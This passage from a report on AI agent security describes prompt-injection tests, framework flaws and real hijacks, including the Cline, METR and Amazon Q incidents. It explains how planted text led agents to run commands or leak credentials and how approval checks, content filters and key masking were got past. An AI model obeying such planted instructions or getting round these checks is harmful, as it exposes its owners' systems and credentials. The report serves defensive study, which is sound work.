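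| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the agent not to execute fixes took little effort and nearly eliminated the attack for seven of the eight models. But many owners deploy such an agent to make repairs, which this instruction forbids. The instruction is also only text in the prompt, and Llama, which still had the means to run commands, did so in almost a third of trials. Removing the command tools would have stopped the attack completely, and Shah recommends read-only access for agents that only need to read logs.

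For the version that told agents to carry out fixes, Shah reports results only for the harmless logs and the six attacks that tried to run the attacker's own code. GPT-4o obeyed those attacks 28 times out of 30, up from 22 when it was only allowed to fix things. Gemini rose from 29 to 30, while Llama unexpectedly fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model obeyed any of those attacks under any version.

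A model can recognise an attack and still do something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials, yet issued dangerous commands in 31. None was the planted command, and Shah describes them as the model's own attempts at investigation and repair. Since Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, the planted text probably had some influence. The evidence for such influence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials and 18% of the trials with harmless logs.

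Exact matching also counts some partly successful attacks as resisted. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a text as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but still issued the rest, a command to change a live system's settings.

Disguise made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attack in all five trials but obeyed another, written to look like a company's own repair procedure, in all five. Disguise also hid attacks from commercial filters. Microsoft's Azure filter flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same attacks once Shah removed the surrounding log format. AWS's filter could not detect the attacks because it did not inspect what an agent's tools returned.

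Shah wrote all the texts by hand and identified dangerous commands with unvalidated patterns. Each trial ended at the first such command, so the figures for dangerous commands don't show what an agent might have done next. A company's agent might also have narrower tools than Shah's, which accepted any command.

Shah's 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's score of zero, 0 to 2.3%, also needs some caution because it treats the 160 trials as independent. The trials used 32 texts, each repeated five times, and a model that refuses a text once is likely to refuse it again. The interval is therefore a poor guide to how Sonnet would respond to a new text from a different attacker, especially one who revises the text after each refusal.

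### Two demonstrations from summer 2026

0DIN, a Mozilla team that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, built an attack that needs only a public code repository. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The project fails to start, and its error message names a setup step that the project's instructions also recommend. Claude Code runs that step as a routine repair. The step fetches a command from a place the attacker controls and runs it, which gives the attacker a shell under the developer's account and any cloud keys available there.

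Code review failed as a safeguard because the final command was never in the repository. The setup script visibly runs whatever it downloads, and a scanner could flag that alone, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they conclude that no scanner would catch the attack. They don't report how many times they tried the attack, which model Claude Code was using, or whether it had to ask permission before running commands.

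A human developer who followed the project's instructions would have run the same script. Setting up someone else's software normally involves running its setup steps, so Claude Code could run the script while still pursuing its user's goal. In the AIShellJack tests, by contrast, the attacker's action usually had nothing to do with tidying up code.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's claims about cyber defence, also matched its attack to the agent's task. Its researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library, and added a malicious program made to look like part of a security checker. They also added a few lines to the README recommending the checker. Then they asked an agent to test the library's security. The agent read the README, inspected the added files, decided they were safe and ran the program.

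This worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers used modes in which a second AI system decides which commands can run without human approval. Neither that system nor the agent's own inspection stopped the attack. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both still ran the program.

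AI Now reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate, so its results cannot be compared with LogJack's. The results do show that a newer model is not automatically safe from an old attack, since the researchers wrote theirs for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models. They stopped once the program ran and did not try to escape a sandbox or reach other systems.

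AI Now concludes that no agent able to run code should read untrusted material, and it urges the US government to reconsider its push for AI in cyber defence. The demonstration supports only the narrower conclusion that these approval systems can let a harmful program through. It did not measure how often such attacks succeed or how many real flaws AI security reviewers find, and both affect whether the reviewers do more harm than good.

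### Flaws in agent frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects a model to its tools. A mistake in the framework can give an attacker more access than the owner meant to give the agent.

The CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes such a mistake in MS-Agent, a framework from ModelScope. Before running a command in its shell tool, MS-Agent compares it with a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker could write a harmful command that matched none of them. If the agent picked up that command from a document it was summarising or code it was analysing, the command would run with all the permissions of the agent's process. The center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified ModelScope in January 2026 but had received neither a statement nor a patch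 when it published its note on 2 March.

In this case, an attacker still has to get the model to output the harmful command. The list of forbidden commands was meant to block such output, but a shell offers many ways to write the same command, so the list will always have gaps. The center instead recommends a list of permitted commands, which is much stronger but gives up some of the flexibility that makes a shell attractive to developers.

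An agent can have this problem even without a shell tool. In May Microsoft (2026) disclosed two flaws in its Semantic Kernel framework and demonstrated one of them on an agent that helped users find hotels. The model supplied the name of a city, and the framework inserted it into a line of code and ran that line. If an attacker got the model to supply code instead of a city, that code ran too. Microsoft's developers had foreseen this and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but the list was incomplete. In the demonstration, one message to the agent was enough to open the calculator on its machine, a harmless stand-in for a malicious program.

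The owner of that agent had given it only a hotel search tool. Someone judging the agent by its list of tools would have thought it could do almost no harm. The flaw affected only agents that used one kind of in-memory search with default settings, and Microsoft fixed it by allowing only a short list of safe operations. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes another incomplete blocklist, in a function that installs software packages for agents. After a second flaw in that function, AWS (2026) advised developers who could not upgrade to keep model-generated input away from it.

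Microsoft's other flaw affected agents that run code in a cloud sandbox. The sandbox worked as designed, but a developer had mistakenly made one of the framework's file-transfer functions available to the model. The function did not check where it saved files, so an attacker could use it to place a program outside the sandbox. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on the destination.

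Microsoft argues that in both cases the model did its job by turning language into tool calls, and that developers must treat everything a model passes to a tool as if an attacker had written it. This makes developers responsible, and they can add the necessary checks. It also means that a framework's developers can't excuse a missing check by pointing to the model's safety training.

In June, Microsoft (2026) described a case that required even less of the model. AutoGen Studio is a Microsoft program for trying out agent designs. If an agent on the same computer opened a malicious web page, code in the page could contact AutoGen Studio and have it start any program under the developer's account. Opening the page was enough, even if the model was not misled by the text and did not choose to run a command.

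Three checks were missing or misplaced, and any one of them, done properly, would have stopped the attack. AutoGen Studio accepted only connections from the same computer, which keeps out a stranger's website in an ordinary browser but not a page loaded by the agent's own browser. The login check skipped this type of connection because the developers expected another part of the software to handle it, and that part never did. AutoGen Studio also started whatever program the incoming request named, without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

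The faulty code was never in a published release, so it exposed only the few developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its unfinished source during a certain period. But like the faulty code, many developer tools trust whatever is running on the same machine, which is less safe once that machine also runs an agent that opens strangers' web pages.

### Tool calls that no model made

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented several attacks, some of which do not involve the model at all. They call the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they found it in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel.

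In these cases, the software ran anything structured as a tool call without verifying that it had come from the model. An attacker who could insert such a call did not have to persuade a model. The owner's standing instructions and the model's training had no effect on the call because no model read it.

The attacks had very different prerequisites. The AWS one required permission to send requests to the agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that a user could put a ready-made tool call in the last message of a request to the AgentCore service, which would run the named tool directly. Suppose a company lets customers talk to an agent that can issue refunds, and its standing instructions tell the model to check the order first. A customer able to send such a request could have obtained a refund without the check. The customer could have used only tools the company had already connected,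 which AWS says limited the potential damage. AWS fixed the service by 31 July, and it now rejects tool calls written by users.

Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer require human approval for a sensitive tool. An attacker who could alter the record of the agent's session could forge that approval, because the software did not compare the approval with the agent's original call. Google added the comparison in July. The same update fixed a related flaw in an optional mode, where the software ran tool calls it found in a user's messages.

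To exploit Vercel's software, an attacker first needed code running inside the agent's sandbox, for example in a malicious package. The software identified legitimate requests for outside tools by a sign that other programs could imitate. It now issues a single-use authorisation each time the model calls a tool, and rejects any request that doesn't match one exactly.

AWS and the researchers disagree about Strands, the open-source software that Ingber and Ivgi say AgentCore is built on. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool call, Strands runs it without querying the model first. In April someone proposed removing this shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. The Hacker News found the shortcut still in place on 5 August. AWS told the researchers that preventing misuse was the customer's responsibility. Its documentation now warns developers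 never to build an agent's message history from input that outsiders can shape.

AWS has a point, because the shortcut is dangerous only in an application that lets untrusted people submit or alter those messages. But a developer who hasn't read that page has little reason to expect a message to act as a command. The shortcut is also harder to justify because Strands has a narrower mechanism for resuming a tool call that the agent itself stored before an interruption.

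None of the official notices addresses whether anyone used these flaws against a real organisation before the fixes.

### The same repair from two sources

Suppose the shop's agent finds a log entry about the order service failing to read its database, with a recommendation to give the service's role wider permissions. On Monday the entry is genuine. An engineer removed a permission the service needed that morning, and the shop's software logged the fault with the standard fix. On Thursday the same words appear in the log because an attacker put them in an order, hoping the agent will widen a role that the attacker can then exploit.

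The agent's command would be identical on both days. A filter that inspects only the command, however good, must therefore either allow it both times or refuse it both times.

The agent could check whether the fault is real. On Thursday it would find that the role had lost no permissions, and a careful agent would stop there. But the attacker might be able to cause a real fault, perhaps with orders that crash the service. The diagnosis would then be correct, and the recommended repair might get the service running again while giving the attacker access to the customer records.

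Knowing where the recommendation came from would help the agent more, but this is hard to establish from a log. The shop's own software wrote the entry on both days, but on Thursday it was copying a customer's words. The agent would therefore need to know who supplied each part of the entry, not just which program wrote it. The shop could label customers' text, but as with the ranks in Codex's prompt, the label would block nothing unless software outside the model acted on it.

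In 0DIN's demonstration, the repository's setup command runs whatever the attacker has most recently put in a location outside the repository. That content could be harmless when a security team inspects it and malicious an hour later, even though neither the command nor the repository has changed.

Some agents treat log text as commands even when no attacker is involved. LogJack's harmless texts include reports of faults that engineers had already repaired, with the steps they took. When allowed to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with the harmless texts. Such an agent might widen a role's permissions again after an engineer had already restored them.

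Shah proposes rules that don't depend on telling a hostile command from a legitimate one. Software outside the model would let the agent read freely, require a person's approval for changes, and block shell commands and permission changes altogether. These rules would stop Thursday's attack, but an engineer would have to make Monday's repair by hand. A person would still have to judge less drastic changes, and could do so no better than the filter unless the approval request showed where the instruction came from.

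The fixes for CoreBreak don't solve this problem either. Vercel's single-use authorisation proves that a tool call came from the model. On Thursday the call would have come from the model, so it would have gone through.

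## Recorded hijacks of working agents

In tests, planted text often gets an agent to run an attacker's command. There is much less public evidence of outsiders doing this to agents in everyday use. In the Nx compromise, for example, malware gave instructions to agents already installed on developers' machines. The other main cases made public between July 2025 and September 2026 involve Amazon's coding assistant, an agent that handled bug reports for the software project Cline, a dashboard that exposed a METR researcher's agents to the internet, and coding assistants that a criminal group tried to steer.

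### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension, which AWS then distributed to its customers. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build pipeline held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline automatically included it in a release.

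The attacker therefore controlled part of the extension, not just text that the agent might read. The added code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent on the programmer's computer. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the code contained commands to delete the programmer's files and cloud resources. An agent started this way normally has the programmer's permissions, which at some companies would include deleting cloud resources.

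The instructions to destroy data reached customers' computers, but the agent never acted on them. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry named after the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue, explains that the code ran when the editor loaded the extension, but its call to the agent failed because of a syntax error. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed nothing in any service or customer environment.

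AWS replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It did not state how many people had installed 1.84.0. Those who had were safe only because the attacker made a syntax error.

On 23 July AWS described an unapproved change that someone had "attempted" and said the issue had not affected any end-users, but by 25 July it acknowledged that the code had gone out with the extension. The finding that nobody lost data comes from AWS itself, but anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check for the syntax error. It is less clear whether the attacker made the error by accident, or whether the model would have obeyed an order to delete everything if it had received one.

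### Cline, January and February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to answer new "issues", the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the model's prompt, so an attacker needed to control only the title to hijack the agent.

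In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that the agent could run shell commands on a temporary machine in the build pipeline. Its GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change Cline's code.

However, the automated workflows in a GitHub repository share a cache, which stores files so that each workflow doesn't have to download them again. The workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases used files from this cache and held the tokens for publishing Cline. Someone who could run commands through the issue-handling agent could tamper with the cached files and wait for the release workflow to use them.

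The security researcher Adnan Khan found this weakness and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) reports that he tested the injection on a copy of the repository and that Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. He contacted Cline on three later dates and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within about half an hour.

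By then someone else had probably used the same method. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, describes recovering a deleted issue from 28 January from archives of public GitHub activity. Its title copied one of Khan's tests, which anyone could see because his copy of the repository was public. The account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan had also noticed strange failures in the nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that a cache-tampering tool he had written could cause. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to hold working publishing tokens for Cline.

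On 17 February someone used Cline's npm token to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line program. The only functional change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced the version. Fewer machines may have been affected than the headline suggests, because one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

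Cline ended the incident by publishing a corrected version and revoking the token. It had meant to revoke that token eight days earlier, on 9 February, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, and two days later told Khan that every old token was invalid. They did replace the tokens for Cline's editor extensions. This probably prevented a much larger incident, since Cline had recently celebrated five million installs and the tokens used for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones.

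The main uncertainty is whether the thief got the npm token through the agent. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have done so but does not state that this one did. Schneider considers it very likely, though not established by Cline's advisory. Bargury, who used an AI agent in his own investigation and published the sessions, says he has high confidence that it happened. The copied title, the failures that began three days later and the use of the token all fit his account, but there is no published log of what the agent did after it read that title.

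Bargury's dates also change who looks responsible. If the theft began on 28 January, it began 12 days before Khan's article, while Cline had still not answered Khan's report. Because the release came eight days after the article, it had looked as if someone had read the article and acted on it. But Khan's public test copy may well have helped the attacker. In an update listed by the AI Incident Database, he says he did not openly test the attack on Cline's own repository.

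The attacker's motive is also disputed. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, because OpenClaw is not malware and the account had just been testing a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for people looking for flaws. Rizwan calls the effect on users low. But whoever held the token could have published anything under Cline's name, and installing an agent on thousands of strangers' computers goes well beyond proving that the token worked.

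### METR's agent dashboard, March 2026

METR tests the abilities of AI models, some before their release. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a rented cloud machine and controlling them through a web dashboard. The researcher had largely left an AI to write the dashboard, and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login check. For several days anyone who found the address could give the agents instructions.

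METR (2026) reports that an outsider asked one of the agents for the key it used to pay for model queries, and obtained it. The attacker also added their own login key to the machine so they could return. METR suspects the attacker had been searching lists of newly registered websites for hastily built AI applications.

METR found that the attacker had compromised one machine and stolen one key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key for queries worth about $600,000. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and to spurious error messages about usage limits, so neither stood out. The model's developer was giving METR free access, so no budget ran out, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on such a key.

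The theft ended when METR realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation. METR then shut down the machine, replaced the credentials on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, and the key worked only with models that were already public, which limited what the attacker could reach. METR's security consultant, Calif, validated these findings and independently checked for further damage.

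METR's account is the only public source for this incident, though it is more credible because METR had little to gain by publishing its own mistakes. The case counts as a hijack because an outsider gave a new goal to an agent that METR's researcher had deployed. But it is weak evidence about planted text, because the attacker typed to the agent through its owner's own controls, and the agent had little sign that the messages came from anyone else. A working login check would have stopped the attack no matter how easily the model could be tricked.

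### UNC6780 and coding assistants, 2026

UNC6780, also called TeamPCP, is a criminal group that tampers with open-source software packages. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, responded to several of its attacks in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Mandiant found that the group stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI programs that scan code for threats.

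The group's methods for controlling what developers installed included compromised developer accounts, malicious copies of packages and altered workflows (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The group's malware then placed files in the project folders from which coding assistants read their settings, and some of these files directed the assistants to run the attackers' scripts. These files resemble the poisoned rules files that Liu and colleagues tested. An assistant that followed these instructions could have run any shell command its developer allowed.

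How often that happened is unclear. The press accounts of Google's and Mandiant's reports name no assistant that obeyed and no victim of this technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the group collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals, so thefts certainly took place. But the malware, called Dustmaker, could also take tokens from the memory of build machines without using an agent. Some of the planted files also set up commands to run automatically when a project started or was built, and these may work without a model. As with Nx, nobody outside the investigation can tell how much the assistants contributed to the thefts.

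Google disabled accounts and other assets behind several of the campaigns in its report, though Mitchell does not say whether UNC6780's campaign was one of them. Google expects other criminals to copy the group because its malware is now openly available.

UNC6780 put text in the comments of its malicious code to make AI scanners fail or skip the file. CTech (2026) reports that this text included schematics for biological and nuclear weapons, which a model's safety training might make it decline to process. Malware could then get through if the scanner's owner treats a refusal to read a file as a pass, although a scanner that declines has not run any commands for the attacker.

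### Demonstrations on agents in build pipelines

Researchers have shown that Cline's setup was not unusual. Its issue-handling agent ran on the Claude Code GitHub Action, which Anthropic offers to any project on GitHub. In a laboratory demonstration, Microsoft (2026) accessed the credentials of an agent running on this software, using text of the kind a stranger could post in an issue or comment.

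Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that withheld the pipeline's secrets when outsiders could trigger the agent. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, and Microsoft planted text that led the agent to use the tool to read the API key billed for its Claude queries. The same method could have exposed other credentials on the machine. Codex's sandbox has a similar gap.

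Microsoft also got past two other safeguards in the test. Claude would probably have refused to reveal something that was obviously a key, and GitHub automatically hides text it recognises as one, so Microsoft disguised the request and had the model change the key's appearance. The demonstration affected no one else's systems. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version that stops the tool from reading the files in question.

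The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, demonstrated a prompt injection attack that uses text planted in GitHub comments. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan confirmed the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Three companies built these agents separately, so the weakness can't be attributed to one developer's mistake. The demonstration does not show how often the attack works or that anyone has used it on a real project.

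Microsoft began its research after noticing injection attempts by outsiders in public repositories that used agents from several companies. In one attempt, the targeted agent could search a repository, read its files and propose changes. Text posing as an ordinary feature request got the agent to propose a change that would have added hidden code to a documentation website to steal visitors' login sessions. The agent didn't need approval for its steps, but the change would have taken effect only if the project had accepted it.

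That agent did what the attacker wanted, but on a copy of the real project. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which texts would succeed. If the attacker also set up the agent there, they hijacked only their own agent. The episode is better evidence that people are preparing such attacks than that they have harmed a project.

### Why build pipelines recur

A build pipeline handles strangers' text alongside valuable credentials. Open-source projects invite strangers to report faults and propose changes, so almost anyone can submit text. The pipeline also needs credentials to publish software. Microsoft notes that the temporary machine running a workflow may receive cloud credentials, publishing tokens and keys for outside services, depending on the project's configuration.

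Pipelines had both of these before anyone added an agent. But a conventional workflow follows fixed steps and normally treats a stranger's bug report as data. When it doesn't, the cause is a programming mistake that can be corrected. The account in the Cline case had tried to exploit such a mistake at New Relic a day earlier, through the name of a code branch. An attacker needs no such mistake to hijack an agent that reads bug reports, because the agent's job is to interpret the text and decide what to do about it.

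Pipeline agents are also easy to set up unsafely. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the researcher RyotaK found that example workflows for Anthropic's software included a setting that let anyone trigger the agent. Cline's workflow used the same setting. In a public repository, an attacker can read the workflow's configuration before attacking to see which tools the agent has.

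An attacker also gains more from hijacking an agent with a publishing token than from hijacking most other agents. Someone who hijacks the online shop's repair agent gets one shop's data, while the same amount of work with a publishing token could put the attacker's code on the computer of everyone who installs the next version of the software.

The pattern may partly reflect where researchers can look. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive, but the logs of a company's internal agent stay with the company. When Mandiant's testers got one company's internal assistant to copy private repositories to an outside account, the public learned of it only because Mandiant described the test. Hijacks of internal agents could be as common as those in public pipelines but leave far less evidence for outsiders to find.

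### How far the hijacks got

The table covers the real cases, including Nx, but not the demonstrations. It separates what the agent did from what the attacker achieved by other means.

| Case | Ran commands for the attacker | Gave the attacker credentials | Led to other systems | Destroyed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | No | No | No | No |
| Nx | Yes, in searching for files | Unclear, because the malware also stole them itself | Not established | None reported |
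| Cline | Very likely | Very likely, by way of the release workflow | Very likely, through the unauthorised release | None reported |
| METR | Not stated | Yes | No other METR system | None reported |
| UNC6780 | Reported, but with no named victim | Not established | Not established | None reported |

Counting only cases where the agent's part is proven, attackers got commands run in one case (Nx) and obtained credentials in another (METR). Neither attack is confirmed to have spread to other systems, and neither caused destruction. Including Cline would add a second case of each kind and one case of spread to other systems. Cline's stolen token and unauthorised release are certain, but the agent's part in the theft is unproven. METR's attacker also reached another system if the model developer's paid service counts as one, but did so by using the stolen key directly.

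The count ends in September 2026. The best-known reports from the next two months, about ARTEX, describe agents that attackers ran themselves, so they would not add to the count.

The true number of hijacks is probably higher, partly because owners may not notice them. METR took weeks to notice an attacker who was using up hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of queries. An attacker who only copied a few files would have been much harder to spot.

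Owners who do notice may disclose the hijack late or play it down. METR published its account in late August, more than five months after the theft began. Early statements from AWS and Cline turned out to be too reassuring, and Cline corrected its statement only after someone used the token it had failed to revoke. Google and Mandiant know of victims they understandably do not name, so nobody else can check what the agents did.

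Counting CVE entries would not help much, because the catalogue omits flaws that gave strangers a way into working pipelines. According to trackr.live, Microsoft's finding, RyotaK's finding and the attacks Guan demonstrated on the three companies' agents received no entries. Amazon Q has one, although its agent never did anything for the attacker.

Public reports can also exaggerate. Headlines present download counts as numbers of compromised machines, and an incident may be counted as an AI hijack even when ordinary malware carried out most of the theft. Better reporting would correct both kinds of error, but the number of hijacks still wouldn't show how likely a given agent is to be hijacked.

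## How one compromised agent leads to other systems

An attacker who hijacks an agent starts with one machine and one set of permissions. From there, the attacker can reach other systems over a network connection, with a stolen or reused identity, or through an agent that those systems already trust. Real attacks often combine these paths, but each needs a different safeguard.

### Three paths between systems

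An attacker can use a compromised machine to connect over the network to others that outsiders can't reach. Companies often protect internal machines less carefully because they expect only their own staff and software to connect. A hijacked agent with a shell is already inside the network and can look for those machines as an intruder would.

Attacker-run agents used this path in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes a two-day operation against universities in East Asia, which Amazon reconstructed after finding the attackers' server open on the internet. The attackers gave agents called Cairn a list of university addresses and told them to get shell access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. Within about 11 minutes they could write files to its server, and in a later session took full control of it. The attackers then supplied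 a connection into the university's network and directed the agents to more machines.

Other attempts failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on one database without gaining control of it, and tried more than 30,000 credential combinations on another server without getting in. An attacker who can reach a system over the network still needs a flaw in it or a working password to break in.

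On the identity path, the attacker uses a key, password or role that belongs to someone else. In a cloud account, this often requires no connection to an internal machine. The intruder in Sysdig's AWS case moved this way, taking on one role after another.

On the trusted-agent path, the attacker writes text in a system they can reach, and an agent that reads it there uses its own permissions to act in a second system. The attacker does not need a connection to the second system or a credential for it. Schneider cites attack scenarios from Cisco in which hidden instructions in a GitHub issue led an agent to take data from private code repositories. The attacker could only post the issue, but the agent could read both the issue and the private code.

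### Is the third path new?

Orca Security, a cloud security company, calls this "AI-induced lateral movement" and describes it as a third way to move between systems, after network and identity. In its main scenario, an attacker breaks into a small program that tracks cloud costs. The attacker can't reach any other machine from there, and the program has permission to do little except change tags, which are labels showing details such as which team owns a cloud machine. The attacker writes instructions into a tag and waits for a security engineer's AI assistant to read them. That assistant may have far more access than the program.

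Orca tested part of this scenario on Prowler, an open-source security scanner with an AI assistant. Orca ran its own copy, let it read a demonstration account, and planted text in one machine's tag. The text got the assistant to change its writing style, list its tools and run one harmless tool. Orca's other example is an online order whose comment field contains instructions for the assistant in Open Mercato, a program for managing sales and customers. Orca presents the harmful version of that attack as a hypothesis.

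The attacker did not move from one system to another in either example. The Prowler test shows, however, that text in a field that few people would think of as an input can influence an agent. Orca acknowledges that making an assistant print things isn't frightening in itself, and that the danger begins when the assistant can take actions. Schneider calls this evidence compelling, which somewhat overstates it because the tests stopped at one harmless tool.

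Schneider argues that compromised agents give attackers a new path between systems, because no earlier technology combined three properties that agents have. Agents connect to many systems, move between them without a person approving each step, and take instructions in ordinary language through the same channel as data. He also writes that six independent organisations reached the same conclusion, but his list includes two projects from OWASP, a software security foundation, and two from the Cloud Security Alliance. Their agreement shows that specialists take the risk seriously, but gives little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

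One objection is that this is the confused deputy problem again. Schneider largely agrees, since he calls the technique a confused-deputy attack. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, a guide to detecting such attacks, uses the same term for getting an agent to hand over its credentials. The user in Hardy's story from Tymshare likewise got the compiler to use its own permission, without stealing a password or finding a new network connection.

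The underlying mistake is the same as Tymshare's, but the scale is much larger. Tymshare's problem involved one program on one computer, and only a user of that computer could cause it. An agent can connect systems that were never linked before, and an attacker only has to be able to write in one of them.

Hardy's remedy was for permission to travel with each request, so that a program could not substitute its own. AWS recommended something similar for agents in August 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a sales employee and a finance employee who use the same agent. Each request carries the employee's department, and the database does not return finance records to the sales employee "regardless of what the agent asks for".

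This stops a sales employee from using the agent to read finance records. It doesn't stop an attack in which a finance employee asks the agent to summarise an invoice that contains a stranger's instructions. If the agent follows those instructions and requests finance records, the database releases them because the finance employee is allowed to read them. The database can check whose permissions the agent is using, but not whose instructions it is following. The remedy still limits the damage to what the finance employee could have done.

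Orca and Schneider are right that defenders should plan for this path separately, because network controls and protections against stolen keys can miss it. But they overstate the case if they mean that the path depends on a new kind of weakness.

### One role for every agent in the account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for building and running agents. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, explains that the service runs each session in its own small virtual machine. This separates agents on the network and on disk, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on other agents through the cloud interface if its role allows it.

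In April 2026 Unit 42 reported a problem it named "Agent God Mode" in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which deploys an agent with one command. The toolkit creates a place for the agent to run, a store for its memory, a repository for its container image (a package of the agent's code and everything needed to run it) and a role that sets its permissions. Unit 42 found that the role's default permissions covered resources across the whole account, instead of only those belonging to the new agent.

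Unit 42 assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent, then worked out what its role allowed. The role had excessive permissions. It could download any container image in the account, including images of software unrelated to agents. It could also read and change other agents' memories, but only with a memory's identifier, which an outsider would have trouble guessing. Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier inside, so an attacker with this role could read and change that agent's memories.

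The role could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters, the separate environments where agents run programs they have written. An interpreter uses its own role, so an attacker could look for one with more permissions than the compromised agent. Torkura points out that this works only if the account has one. Finally, the role could send requests to any other agent, which opened the trusted-agent path between all of them.

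Suppose the online shop used the toolkit to deploy a public agent that answers questions about deliveries and an internal agent that issues refunds. Someone who hijacked the delivery agent could download the refund agent's code, read its conversations and ask it for a refund. The refund agent might refuse a suspicious request, but it might not recognise this one as suspicious if whoever wrote its instructions assumed that only the shop's staff and software could contact it.

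Torkura's company, Mitigant, sells simulated attacks, and he turned Unit 42's finding into one. He set up two agents, gave one of them the toolkit's role and had it attack the other in all four ways. The simulation took about four minutes, mostly for setup, and the attack took less than one. A single request for the other agent's memory returned customer conversations and API credentials. Because one agent was malicious from the start, the simulation shows what the role permits, but not how easily an outsider could hijack an agent that has it.

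Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS said the automatically created roles were for development and testing and "should never be used in a production system". It advised customers to write their own roles and added a warning to its documentation.

AWS added the warning after Unit 42's report, too late for anyone who had already deployed an agent, though it was reasonable to favor convenience in a toolkit meant for experiments. Developers also tend to keep defaults that work, and this one caused no problems until someone attacked it. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* notes that the problem has no CVE entry because it is a default, not a bug. A company that relies on CVE entries to find its weaknesses would therefore have missed it.

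### AgentCorruption

Unit 42 had assumed an agent that was already compromised. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells agent security, demonstrated how an outsider could compromise one. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), Zenity published the attack on 8 October 2026, alongside a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto.

ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that researchers built a publicly accessible agent with Strands, the AWS framework in the CoreBreak dispute, and the framework's web tool. In the attack, they controlled only what they typed to the agent. With one prompt, they got it to collect its own temporary credentials from the metadata service and include them in its answer. They could then use the credentials without the agent.

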